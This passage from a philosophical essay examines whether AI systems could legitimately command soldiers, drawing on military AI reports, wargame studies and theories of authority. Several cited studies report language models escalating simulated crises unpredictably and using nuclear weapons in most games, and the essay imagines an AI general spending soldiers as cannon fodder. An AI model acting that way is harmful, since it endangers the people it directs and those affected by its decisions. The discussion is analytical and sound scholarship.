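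In the other exercise, Army strategists drew up a policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. The lead facilitator pointed out that the students had failed to consider Taiwan, which did not appear in the scenario, their papers or Donovan's output.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot perform abductive reasoning, by which they mean inferring something new in an unprecedented situation. They acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal, and two exercises cannot support such a general claim. The students also missed Taiwan, so the second exercise does not show that people reason better. Neither exercise had a comparison group that planned without AI, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The first exercise still gives reason for caution about timing, because the team stopped looking for alternatives before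 it understood the plan.

CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) reports on a Chinese planning system that combines language models with live battlefield data to show a battalion commander the main dangers and what information is missing. According to the article, Bo Huang of the National University of Defence Technology and colleagues published a paper on the system in the journal *Command Control and Simulation* on 12 March 2026. The researchers tested it against five military experts, with an average of 12 years' service, in a simulated landing on a defended beach.

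The headline figure is that decisions were 43% faster, but accounts differ on the baseline. CW Pakistan's headline compares the system with human commanders, while its text says that the command team acted 43% faster "than before". The second version would mean that people decided faster with the system's help, which is an argument for having AI advise people rather than command them. It is also unclear whether "43% faster" means 43% less time per decision or 43% more decisions per hour. A decision that used to take ten minutes would take 5.7 minutes in the first case and about 7 in the second.

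Another figure, accuracy above 90%, measures how well the system recalled important data while the enemy was jamming communications, not how often its decisions were right. At one point the system noticed that the enemy's reserves were unaccounted for and made a useful recommendation to send reconnaissance units, according to the Ukrainian outlet Focus' *Китайський військовий ШІ перевершив командирів-людей під час десантної операції*. Focus also reports that the system has no baseline for a commander without a record of past decisions, and that nobody has tested it in cities or mountains.

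Much of the press coverage goes back to the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper whose earlier reporting on the journal caused a dispute. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* challenged the newspaper's account of a December 2023 paper in the journal. Shares in Baidu, a technology company, had fallen 11.5% in a day after that account appeared. The journal belongs to a research institute of a state-owned shipbuilder that also supplies the military. A single simulated landing with five experts is thin evidence for the 43% figure, though the dispute and the journal's ownership don't make it false.

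### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have let language models make the decisions themselves, usually as national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models, each of which played eight fictional countries at once for 14 turns. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

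That experiment had no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with models simulating such experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on much, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario significantly affected the models' choices.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more readily when the scenario had a deadline.

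The results cannot show how well a model would command troops, because a model playing a president in a text game may treat the game as fiction, and managing a nuclear crisis is a different job from moving a platoon. But the effect of the deadline matters for the tempo premise, which assumes that time pressure impairs a machine's judgement less than a person's.

### The tempo argument

The second premise predates current AI. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001), Thomas Adams argued that new military systems would be too fast and too numerous for people to direct, and would produce more data than people could use. Following Adams, Sparrow and Henschke conclude that armies may have little choice but to hand many decisions over to AI.

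Officers often explain the advantage of speed with the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A side that completes the cycle faster can act again while its opponent is still responding to the previous move. *LANPAC 2026* (Lacdan, 2026) reports that US Army leaders at a symposium in Honolulu in May 2026 said decision-making speed would be among the keys to dominance in the Pacific.

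Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, make the strongest version of the argument in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*. They criticize the US policy of using AI to assist people while a human keeps control of high-stakes decisions. Its defenders usually argue that people and machines must do better together because each has abilities the other lacks. Hill and Gerras reply that a good decision-maker can still make a system worse if the rest of it has to wait for her. The situation changes while she is thinking, so her decision is slightly out of date when it arrives, and the decisions that depend on it are later still.

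They expect people in this position to improvise, and they describe three ways of doing so:

- Staff may bundle many small recommendations into one approval, so that nobody looks at the individual items.
- They may accept recommendations without the scrutiny that procedures require, as the officers who used Lavender described.
- They may change the system's settings without permission, for instance by letting it handle more decisions automatically or by hiding details that take time to read.

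The title refers to an old television comedy in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that moves too fast. They hide the unwrapped ones in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates, concludes that the women are keeping up, and has the belt sped up. A general who looked only at the number of overdue approvals could make the same mistake.

Hill and Gerras conclude that AI systems that make lethal decisions without human intervention are probably inevitable. Their account of how staff behave under pressure is plausible, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If officers approve every order without reading it, their approval adds little safety, and removing it would save a few seconds per order. Their carelessness is not evidence that the machine's decisions are good, and an army could also respond to it by using the system for fewer tasks.

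The tempo argument is also weaker for orders to people than for weapons. Hill and Gerras are mainly concerned with "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, in which every step except human approval may be automatic. Suppose an officer takes 90 seconds to approve something that software could approve in one second. If an automatic gun then needs 5 seconds to respond, replacing the officer with software cuts the total from 95 seconds to 6. If a platoon needs 10 minutes to read the order, pick up its equipment and walk to its new position, the total falls by only 13%, from 11.5 minutes to about 10.

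In *The AI Commander Problem* (2022), James Johnson argues that armies cannot have both the efficiency of AI and meaningful human control, because working closely with a machine changes how people think about their decisions. AI systems could therefore become commanders in practice while officially remaining advisers. Sparrow and Henschke treat this drift as one reason to expect minotaurs, whereas Johnson sees in it a reason to distrust any promise that a person will remain in charge.

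### 120 proposals an hour

Suppose an AI system at a headquarters proposes orders, and an officer needs 90 seconds to review each one. She can clear 40 an hour. If the system makes 120 proposals an hour, 80 are still waiting at the end of the first hour, and a proposal that arrives then will wait two hours. After an eight-hour shift, the backlog is 640. Most proposals will be useless by the time she reads them, because the units concerned will have moved.

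| Remedy | What happens to the 120 proposals | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | Three officers clear all of them | Proposals still queue when many arrive at once |
| Fewer proposals | The system submits the 40 most important, and one officer clears them | The system chooses what the officer sees |
| Advance limits | 90 routine orders go out without review, and one officer reviews the other 30 in 45 minutes | Mistakes within the limits reach the soldiers |
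| No review | All 120 go out at once | Only the soldiers can stop a mistake |

Adding reviewers shortens the queue but not the review itself. Even with a hundred officers, the platoon's order would take 90 seconds to approve, and the platoon has only 60. Three officers are enough only if proposals arrive evenly. If 12 arrive in the same minute, each officer has four to review, and the last ones wait six minutes. Keeping three officers on duty around the clock also requires at least nine in total, and two of those on duty may approve orders that send different units down the same narrow road.

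Asking for fewer proposals gives the reviewer time to think, and it may do little harm if many of the 120 were trivial. But the system then decides which proposals reach her. If it ranks a dangerous order as routine or leaves out an option she would have preferred, she will probably never know.

Setting limits in advance, as in the bounded arrangement, lets the officer think before the battle, when she has more time. An army that sets such limits openly can also test them and record who approved them. The improvisations that Hill and Gerras fear would produce much the same arrangement, but untested.

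Reviewing an order is worth the delay if the review prevents more harm, on average, than the delay causes. Let *p* be the share of proposed orders that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong orders that the reviewer catches, *H* the harm that a wrong order does and *D* the average harm from the delay. The condition is then that *pcH* is greater than *D*.

Suppose 5% of orders are wrong, the reviewer catches half of those, and a wrong order causes eight casualties on average. Each review then prevents 0.05 × 0.5 × 8 = 0.2 casualties on average. If a supply truck can safely wait 90 seconds for the review, the delay causes close to zero casualties, so the army should review the order.

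For the platoon, review increases casualties. If the order is right but arrives too late, the artillery also causes eight casualties. The order is right 95% of the time, so the delay causes 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 casualties on average, far more than the 0.2 that review prevents. With these assumptions, review would reduce casualties only if the system were wrong more than two-thirds of the time, and no sensible army would use such a system.

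The tempo argument therefore supports skipping review only for orders where delay would be very harmful and the system is known to be fairly reliable. Those are far fewer than all the decisions a commander makes. An army also has to know *p* to do this calculation, and the wargames described above do not provide it.

### Mission command and officers' judgement

Armies already have a way to act quickly without sending every decision to headquarters. In mission command, a superior states the aim and subordinates choose how to reach it. A captain might have orders to keep the enemy from crossing a bridge before dusk, and decide for herself whether to block the road, destroy the bridge or ambush the approach. If conditions change, she can change her plan without asking. Scores of officers can make such decisions at the same time because they don't have to wait for approval.

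Wilcox and Metcalf consider the philosophy of mission command the US military's core strategic advantage and think that uncritical use of AI threatens it. They cite US Army doctrine, which separates the "art of command" from the "science of control". The art includes judgement, experience and the ability to lead frightened people, while the science consists of the procedures and information systems that support it. They accept that AI can help with the science. But mission command also requires mutual trust, a shared understanding of the situation and subordinates who use their initiative, and they doubt that a force can keep these if software does the thinking.

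The loss would be most obvious when communications fail. Soldiers who know the purpose of an operation can carry on without orders, but a platoon that has only been given orders like "move 50 metres east" has little to go on once the enemy jams its radio. An army that relied on detailed machine orders would therefore depend more on its network, which would give the enemy a stronger reason to attack that network.

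Mission command can fail when the person on the spot doesn't know enough. The platoon in the building is free to use its initiative, but it knows nothing about the artillery. *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage through AI-Driven Data Management* argues that AI could strengthen mission command by managing the information that decentralised leaders need. The system would warn the platoon that shells were about to land, and the platoon leader would decide what to do. With 60 seconds left, a warning may differ little from an order, but she could choose a cellar or a back door that the system had missed.

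An AI could also practise a form of mission command by ordering a company to hold a bridge and leaving the method to its captain. The AI would lose some of its ability to coordinate movements in detail, but the soldiers could act on what they saw. This approach avoids much of the objection about initiative, though neither Sparrow and Henschke nor their critics discuss it at length. It does not provide the trust between a commander and her troops, which Wilcox and Metcalf think depends on an emotional bond that a machine cannot have.

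The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a more personal tool, an imagined AI agent called "Niner+" that trains alongside one battlegroup commander until it can model how she thinks, and then serves as her digital twin. It could help her staff anticipate her wishes. But like the Chinese system, it would have difficulty with a commander who has no record of decisions, and it might copy her old habits when a new enemy required something else.

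A slower danger, Wilcox and Metcalf warn, is that people who routinely leave the thinking to machines may lose the judgement that a career normally builds. Officers need that judgement to supervise an AI or set its limits in advance. A lieutenant may take 15 years or more to reach battalion command, so an army that automated junior officers' decisions might not discover the damage until it had no experienced commanders to repair it.

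No study appears to have measured this in military officers, but there is some evidence from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without the AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before its introduction. The study was observational, so something else may have changed in the meantime, but the drop appeared within months.

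### Protecting soldiers from avoidable risk

The third premise gives AI command its moral appeal. Sparrow and Henschke argue that a system which combines data from drones, satellites and helmet cameras may have a much better view of a battle than any soldier in it. Once the system is reliable enough, a soldier who overrules it endangers himself and the people around him. They cite a US Army plan for a mixed-reality headset that might include a "digital battlefield assistant". The Army's wording suggests an adviser, but they expect soldiers to end up treating its advice as orders, partly because ignoring it would come to seem reckless.

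The duty to protect troops supports AI command only if the evidence shows that AI command protects them best. Automation has already caused some friendly fire. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence system classified a British Tornado returning to base as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew had little time to decide and fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado. An experienced operator with more time or better information might have recognised the aircraft.

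Preventing friendly fire also doesn't usually require a system that gives orders. A display that shows where friendly units are, or a device that blocks a gun from firing at them, would be enough and would leave other decisions to people. The premise supports AI orders only where a warning would be too slow or where several units have to move together. The platoon's situation could qualify if three other platoons were leaving through the same street.

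A commander has duties to civilians as well as to her own troops. A system that minimised friendly casualties might fire at every doubtful vehicle, including those carrying civilians. Hill and Gerras suggest that an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk could still make more compassionate choices than a person working from an AI's recommendations. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others, in which people who believed that an algorithm had selected job applicants judged those applicants less capable of complex thoughts and emotions. If people viewed targets selected by an algorithm similarly, keeping a person in the loop might lead to less mercy than people hope. But hiring is very different from combat, and nobody has shown that a compassionate military AI exists.

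### What military AI systems did in 2026

Public accounts from 2026 mostly describe AI systems that make recommendations and draft plans. In the war with Iran, AI played a key part in identifying targets and planning "mission packages" for the United States and Israel, according to Malcolm Davis, an Australian defence analyst quoted in Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China’s military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026). A mission package sets out which forces will take part in an operation. Human staff would otherwise do this work before a commander gave the order. Davis is an outside observer, and his remark does not establish how closely anyone checked the plans.

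NATO uses its version of the Maven Smart System, a military data platform, for some low-risk drafting. NATO Allied Command Transformation describes a tool that drafts an exercise's storyline, which planners then edit. Ukraine's head of defence AI predicts a large role for such software, but describes the winning system as the one that understands its data better and "proposes solutions" (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*).

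Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a two-week training simulation in which 61 students acted as the staff of the US Army's 25th Infantry Division while a language-model agent played the headquarters commanding them. The aim was to let staffs practise without tying up a real headquarters, and the exercise did not move any actual troops.

China's armed forces want more AI in command, though outsiders know little about what they already have. CSET's *China’s Military AI Wish List* found requests to buy decision-support systems for several levels of command, but the requests don't show that working systems exist. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* states that it is impossible to measure accurately how far the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has integrated AI, and reports that Chinese researchers see AI-enabled battlefield command as a distant prospect. These findings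 cast doubt on headlines about an AI commander already in service. CW Pakistan itself describes the battalion system it covers as a decision-support tool.

The PLA's official position resembles the American one. Lim (2026) reports in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the PLA's newspaper has repeatedly promised that final authority and responsibility will stay with the human commander, though machines may sort data and draft options. According to DT Next, the newspaper has also summed up the preferred model as "humans plan and AI executes", a division of roles that a minotaur team would reverse.

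Chinese researchers have reportedly gone further, but only in the laboratory, and humans still control real headquarters. CASAWI's *World’s First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab* describes an AI that takes a senior commander's place in large simulations, because real commanders are too few and too busy to take part in many of them. The account is second-hand, but the motive is believable, since simulations that need a general can run only a few times a year.

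The closest thing to AI command in an actual war may be software that distributes targets among artillery crews. Sparrow and Henschke cite a 2022 press report about Ukrainian software that works somewhat like a ride-hailing app, matching a target with a suitable weapon nearby. The software only gives advice if an officer really chooses among the matches, but it comes close to command if crews receive targets directly or the officer has no time to compare the options.

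## Whether a machine's order can bind a person

Even if AI command made an army faster and kept more of its soldiers alive, a soldier could still ask why he has to obey it. The army's power to punish him doesn't give him a duty to obey, just as a mugger's threat doesn't give anyone a duty to hand over a wallet. Here, an order binds someone if he ought to carry it out because of who or what issued it, and does wrong if he refuses without a good excuse.

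The fact that people obey a machine is poor evidence that they have a duty to. The volunteers in Manitoba renamed files when a robot told them to, but that does not show that the robot had any right to give the order. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that researchers have written much more about whether automated decisions are fair than about what entitles the people who control the systems to make them. They add that theorists who do raise the question often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance.

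### Raz's test of authority

The most influential modern answer comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting his will to another's. He called his answer the service conception, because he thought that an authority's job is to serve the people it directs. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he built it from three claims:

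- Under the dependence thesis, an authority should base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. These need not be selfish reasons. A soldier has reasons to protect his comrades and to avoid killing civilians, as well as to stay alive.
- Under the normal justification thesis, the usual way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that the person would follow those reasons better by accepting the orders as binding than by trying to work out what to do himself.
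- Under the pre-emption thesis, a legitimate order replaces some of the recipient's own reasons. He does not add it to the other considerations and weigh them all again.

Raz had illustrated the last claim in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) with a soldier called Jeremy, whose commanding officer orders him to take a tradesman's van. A friend gives Jeremy good reasons to disobey. Jeremy admits the friend may be right but thinks it isn't for him to decide. He would refuse an order to commit an atrocity, but this is an ordinary order. Raz called such an order an exclusionary reason, because it is a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

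Raz later added an independence condition, which requires that getting the right answer matter more, on the question at hand, than deciding for oneself. Even if software chose better husbands and wives than people choose for themselves, it would have no authority over whom they marry. During an artillery attack, though, most soldiers would rather be safe than decide for themselves where to stand.

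Raz was writing about one person's authority over another, but his test concerns results, so a machine could in principle pass it. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, applies the test to AI in government and begins by distinguishing theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A system that locates artillery accurately is a theoretical authority, much like a good weather forecaster. On Raz's account, it becomes a practical authority if the platoon would do better by following the system's orders than by hearing its warning and choosing a response.

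A system can have authority over people without knowing more than they do. When two aircraft approach each other at the same height, either could climb, and the collision-avoidance system TCAS helps by telling one to climb and the other to descend. An AI that sends platoons down different streets so that they don't block each other could have authority for the same reason, even if any platoon leader could have drawn up the plan.

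Even if a system predicts well, its orders fail the dependence thesis if it bases them on the wrong reasons. An AI trained to maximise enemy deaths might fight well and still order an attack that the soldiers had no reason to make. Robodebt failed in a similar way, because averaged earnings were the wrong basis for a debt.

People subject to an authority must also be able to tell that it meets Raz's conditions. Raz accepted this, but Placani (2021) doubts that they can. Soldiers would find it especially hard, because an army might keep its system's error rates secret. They would not have to verify each order, though. A platoon that had trained with the system for months and had seen accurate figures for its mistakes could know a good deal about how far to trust it before anyone told them to leave the building.

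### A soldier who is right 70% of the time

Suppose a soldier choosing between two actions picks the right one 70% of the time. An AI picks the right one 95% of the time in familiar situations, meaning those similar to the ones its developers trained and tested it on, but only 40% of the time in unfamiliar ones. Out of 1,000 orders, 800 concern familiar situations and 200 concern unfamiliar ones.

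| What the soldier does | Right in familiar cases | Right in unfamiliar cases | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses his own judgement | 560 of 800 | 140 of 200 | 70% |
| Always obeys | 760 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 84% |
| Refuses in exactly the unfamiliar cases | 760 of 800 | 140 of 200 | 90% |
| Spots half of the unfamiliar cases and mistakes a quarter of the familiar ones for unfamiliar | 710 of 800 | 110 of 200 | 82% |

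In the last row, the soldier obeys in 600 familiar cases, and the AI is right in 570 of them. He wrongly relies on himself in the other 200 familiar cases and gets 140 right, which brings the total to 710. Of the 200 unfamiliar cases, he uses his own judgement in the 100 he spots and gets 70 right. He obeys in the 100 he misses, and the AI gets 40 of those right.

The AI passes Raz's test if one compares 84% with 70%, but it fails in unfamiliar situations, where the soldier is right 70% of the time and the AI 40%. Raz thought authority could be partial. In *The Morality of Freedom* he suggested that a government with authority over most people on drug safety might have none over an expert pharmacologist. On this approach the AI has authority in familiar situations but none in unfamiliar ones, which would suggest giving soldiers a right to refuse.

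Yet the right to refuse leaves the soldier in the last row worse off, even though the AI is unreliable in the situations he is trying to avoid. His chance of being right rises by 30 percentage points each time he spots an unfamiliar case, but falls by 25 each time he mistakes a familiar case for an unfamiliar one. Familiar cases are four times as common, so a modest tendency to make that mistake outweighs the benefit.

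If the soldier spots a share *s* of the unfamiliar cases and mistakes a share *m* of the familiar ones for unfamiliar, he makes 840 + 60*s* − 200*m* right choices per 1,000. Refusing therefore helps only if *m* is less than 0.3 times *s*. If he spots half of the unfamiliar cases, he does better than he would by always obeying only if he misjudges less than 15% of the familiar ones. If he spots all of them, that limit rises to 30%.

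He would do worse still if he refused whenever he disagreed. With only two options, that means always acting on his own judgement, so he would be back at 70%. The best argument for Raz's pre-emption thesis is that people can benefit from an authority that knows better only if they sometimes follow it when they think it is wrong.

His disagreement with the AI is still informative when he combines it with other signs. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree in 364 of the 1,000 cases, and the AI is right in 252 of those (69%). It is right in 228 of the 256 disagreements in familiar situations (89%), but in only 24 of the 108 in unfamiliar ones (22%). Disagreement alone is therefore a poor reason to refuse an order, but he has a good reason if he also notices that the situation is unfamiliar. Training should concentrate on recognising what the system handles badly, such as a type of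 building or a civilian festival that never appeared in its data.

Someone other than the soldier could also do some of the sorting. Suppose a commander sets limits in advance that let the soldier decide for himself in half of the unfamiliar cases but also, needlessly, in 5% of the familiar ones. The result is 86%, which is better than constant obedience, and nobody has to make a difficult judgement about the machine during a battle.

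The percentages are calculated as if all mistakes were equally bad, which they seldom are. Compared with constant obedience, the soldier in the last row makes 50 more mistakes in familiar cases and 30 fewer in unfamiliar ones. If mistakes in unfamiliar cases did more than about 1.7 times as much harm on average as mistakes in familiar ones, his refusals would reduce the total harm. A right to refuse can therefore be justified even when it leads to fewer correct decisions, provided that it prevents the worst mistakes.

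Some philosophers think this kind of reasoning undermines exclusionary reasons altogether. Quigley, writing about the state in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, argues that an automatic habit of obeying, which people can break when necessary, is likely to produce better results than a rule that excludes their own reasons. If so, Raz would have to prefer the habit, because he justifies authority by its results. A soldier with such a habit might move as soon as an order arrives but stop if something is plainly wrong.

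Raz partly answered this by distinguishing clear mistakes from great ones. Someone who adds up thirty whole numbers and one decimal fraction and gets a whole number has clearly made a mistake, though it may be tiny. A total that is wrong by thousands may look fine until someone repeats the whole sum. An authority's orders could fail to bind when they are clearly wrong, and its subjects still wouldn't have to check every order. An army could tell soldiers to refuse an order to enter a river that isn't on the system's map, without asking them to reconsider the whole plan. The soldiers would still be exposed to great mistakes that aren't clear, and the platoon's order might be one of these.

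### Orders from something that cannot hold anyone to account

Raz's critics object that being right doesn't give anyone a right to be obeyed. You might be much richer if you let a neighbour who is brilliant with money tell you what to do with your savings. Ignoring her would be foolish, but it would not wrong her, and she could not demand an explanation. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, concludes that Raz offers the wrong kind of reasons for authority. Darwall holds that a legitimate order does replace the recipient's own reasons, but only because the recipient is accountable to someone for complying.

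Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, describes two ways to give a man a reason to step off your foot. You could get him to see that you are in pain, so that he wants the pain to stop. Anyone able to help would have the same reason to act, and a groan could convey it as well as words. Or you could demand that he move. If he accepts the demand as valid, he accepts that you have the authority to make it and that you may complain if he stays. Darwall calls this kind of reason second-personal because it exists only within a relationship in which one person can make claims on another.

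By Darwall's definition, one person has practical authority over another if and only if the second has a reason of this kind to comply with the first's valid demands and is responsible to the first for doing so. He gives the obligations within a military chain of command as an example. A review of his book *The Second-Person Standpoint* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. If the order is valid and the private doesn't do them, he has not only made a mistake but also, in some sense, wronged the sergeant.

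It is hard to see how a soldier could wrong an AI system by staying in a building. Someone with a claim against another person can insist on it, waive it, ask for compensation or forgive. A present-day system can output the words "I forgive you", but few people would think this settled anything. Whoever gives an order must also be accountable to the person who receives it. In a passage that Metapsychology's *The Second-Person Standpoint* quotes, Darwall writes that "addresser and addressee are committed alike to their mutual accountability". A sergeant who gives an absurd order has to answer for it, at least in principle, to the private as well as to the captain. The reviewer is not convinced that making a demand commits people to as much as Darwall thinks, but ordinary military practice does make each side somewhat accountable to the other.

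The philosopher Richard De George had earlier denied that objects can be subject to authority. In the passage that Weggemans quotes, he wrote that we own things and may have the authority to use them, but they are only the field over which authority extends. He found animals more ambiguous, since a well-trained dog responds to orders. Weggemans follows De George in holding that all authority depends on human social settings. If so, an AI is an odd candidate for a commander, because everyone else in a chain of command, up to the top general, also takes orders and can breach them. A system that nobody can put under a duty does not fit in that chain, even if it follows instructions perfectly.

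On these views, the system's output can still matter. Darwall imagines someone who carefully avoids stepping on people's feet and treats this as a supremely important rule, but denies that he is answerable to anyone for following it. A soldier could likewise deny that he owes an AI obedience, yet in practice do everything Raz asks by following its instructions every time and even refusing to reconsider them.

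Whether this counts as authority depends partly on the definition. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, prefer a minimal one, under which practical authority is normative authority over action rather than belief, and this leaves the machine's status open. But the choice between Raz and Darwall has practical consequences when a soldier disobeys. He was unwise to ignore the order if it only gave him excellent reasons to act, but if it bound him, someone may call him to account, which in an army can mean a court martial.

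### Authority borrowed from a person

Defenders of AI command can accept everything Darwall says and still reply that the system needs no authority of its own. A driver who runs a red light has broken a rule that people made and chose to announce with a coloured lamp, rather than wronged the light. Similarly, a captain could order her company to follow the system's instructions in one valley until dawn. A driver in the company who then ignores the system disobeys the captain, to whom he is accountable and who can answer his complaints.

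This reply seems right for the bounded arrangement, and it explains why the limits matter. The captain cannot pass on authority that she doesn't have, so the system cannot order the drivers to loot a village on her behalf. Outside the valley, or after dawn, its instructions are only advice. She must also be entitled to delegate to a machine, and Justice Perry's warning about Australian officials suggests that a power to delegate to people may not extend to software.

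The comparison with a traffic light becomes weaker as the system gets more discretion. A light has three colours, and whoever installed it knew what each would require of drivers. When a captain authorises a general AI to give orders and it tells a platoon to cross a square, she may never have imagined that order. The same can happen when she lets a sergeant use his judgement, but the sergeant is accountable for what he decides. With an AI, the captain has to take on the accountability the sergeant would have had, as well as her own.

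The captain may not be the only person whose choices shape the orders. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) is mainly about chatbots, but two of its points apply here. The first is that what a person may properly do depends on the relationship, so a boss may give orders to an employee but an employee may not give orders to a boss. The second is that relationships with AI systems are "layered", because the company that provides the system stands between it and the person and influences what happens. If a supplier's update makes the system more likely to risk infantry, the soldiers it directs are partly subject to the decisions of a company outside the chain of command. The captain's authority covers those orders only if she, or someone above her, knows about the update and accepts it.

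Borrowed authority also has to come from somebody who can still renew or cancel it. Suppose the captain dies and the platoon loses contact with headquarters, but the system keeps issuing orders. Armies have rules about who takes over, so the next officer in line could renew or cancel the system's mandate. If nobody can, the soldiers may still be wise to follow its instructions, but its claim to command them weakens over time. An army could deal with this fairly easily by making each grant of authority expire unless a named officer extends it.

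### Respect for people as ends

Most people who dislike the idea of machines commanding humans probably feel that it would wrong those at the bottom of the chain of command, and aren't thinking about theories of authority. Sparrow and Henschke try to find out why they feel this way.

One explanation comes from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that we should always treat human beings as ends and never solely as means. Applied to AI command, the argument is that ordering someone into danger is acceptable only if the order respects their capacity to make free choices, and only something capable of respect can give such an order respectfully. A machine is not capable of respect, so on this view its orders reduce soldiers to tools.

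Sparrow and Henschke reply that human commanders also use soldiers for larger purposes, and that soldiers agree to this when they enlist. This reply challenges the premise about what respect requires, because if using someone for a military purpose always treated him as a mere tool, even a human commander could not rightly give a dangerous order. Anyone who makes the objection therefore has to show why an order from a machine is worse than the same order from a human.

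The weakest premise seems to be that whatever gives the order must be capable of respect. In December 1969 the US government drew birthdates from a glass container to decide the order in which it would draft young men. The container was incapable of respect, but a critic of the draft would blame the government. A few supporters even thought chance was more respectful than a local board whose members could favour their friends' sons. Likewise, the people who put an AI in command can fail to respect its soldiers, or can respect them by, for instance, testing the AI properly, explaining its orders afterwards and listening to complaints.

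The Kantian worry still applies to systems that leave people no room to use their judgement. Sparrow and Henschke quote the journalist Noam Scheiber, who wrote that automation often makes workers "resemble robots" more than it replaces them with robots. A grid control system that asks a line worker to confirm that everyone is clear treats him as someone whose knowledge counts. If the same system penalised him for each second he hesitated, it would be treating him as a tool. A human supervisor could set up either arrangement, with or without AI.

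### Arbitrary power

Sparrow and Henschke find another version of the objection in republican political philosophy, a tradition they associate with Philip Pettit. Republicans in this sense think that laws are compatible with freedom if they result from deliberation that tracks citizens' interests. They think people are unfree if they can do as they wish only because someone powerful happens to let them, as when a slave has a kind master. On this view, machines' power over people is always arbitrary because machines cannot take part in giving and answering reasons.

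Here too Sparrow and Henschke reply that soldiers are already, arguably, subject to their superiors' arbitrary power. They hope that commanders use it in ways they could justify to their troops, but accept that military necessity sometimes requires otherwise. But armies have spent centuries limiting what officers can do to soldiers, through regulations, courts martial and complaint procedures. If subjection to arbitrary power is a regrettable part of having an army, its existence is a poor reason to add more.

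A better reply is that a machine's power need not be arbitrary in the republican sense, which depends on whether other people can check the power and contest its use. An AI that works within published limits, records each order and is subject to review might dominate soldiers less than a sergeant with a grudge. London's ambulance managers were wrong about how crews would react to impartial software, but it was reasonable to want impartiality.

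The premise about reasons is also less secure than it was when Sparrow and Henschke wrote, because language models can now state reasons for a recommendation and respond to objections. It is doubtful that this amounts to taking part in deliberation, since the explanation may not describe how the system arrived at its output, and the system can easily produce an answer that satisfies the listener. This hardly matters for the platoon, because no commander, human or machine, could hold a discussion in 60 seconds. In such cases, the person who answers for the order has to account for it afterward, and can do so only if the system has kept a usable record.

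Stone and Mittelstadt's question about the people in control helps identify the real danger. A general who can privately adjust how much an AI values each battalion has enormous, arbitrary power over its soldiers, who may never find out because the AI makes that power harder to see. This is a reason to restrict who can change the AI's settings.

### A commander that does not care

Soldiers may also fear that a machine won't care whether they die. Sparrow and Henschke imagine AI generals using people as cannon fodder to clear the way for a more powerful unmanned system. They separate the fear that AI will risk lives unnecessarily from the objection that it shouldn't make decisions about lives at all. The fear, they write, is a doubt about the AI's effectiveness, and evidence that it wins battles with fewer casualties should eventually settle it.

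A low casualty total over a whole campaign would not show whether an AI had weighed soldiers' lives acceptably against other losses. Suppose three soldiers would probably die under one plan to take a bridge, while no soldiers would die under another, but it would destroy an unmanned vehicle the army can't replace for a month. The AI can choose only if its objective implies some relative weight for soldiers' lives and vehicles. It might save many lives through better planning and still sacrifice a few for too little, so someone would have to examine its particular choices to judge whether that weight was acceptable.

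Human generals make the same trade-offs, usually without writing down a number. The machine is better in one respect, because people can inspect and argue about a number in its objective. But a commander who will have to write to the parents of the dead has a strong motive to look for a plan that loses neither the soldiers nor the vehicle, whereas an AI has whatever motive its developers managed to give it. Caring about soldiers can also lead a commander to decide badly, as when an officer holds back a platoon he is fond of and another platoon suffers for it.

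A lack of care doesn't stop an order from being binding. Soldiers have to obey even a callous lieutenant, though callousness is a good reason not to promote someone. Likewise, the objection from care bears more on whether an army should put an AI in command than on whether soldiers must obey it once the army has done so.

### What obedience to a machine expresses

Sparrow and Henschke are most troubled by the objection that putting people under a machine's command seems to express the idea that machines are more important, or at least better, although humans are valuable in a way that machines are not. They don't claim to have an answer, but their general reply, that human command raises the same problem, can be extended to this objection. A general commands a private without anyone concluding that the general's life is worth more. Rank expresses a division of labour, and people in decent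 armies know that it doesn't measure a person's worth.

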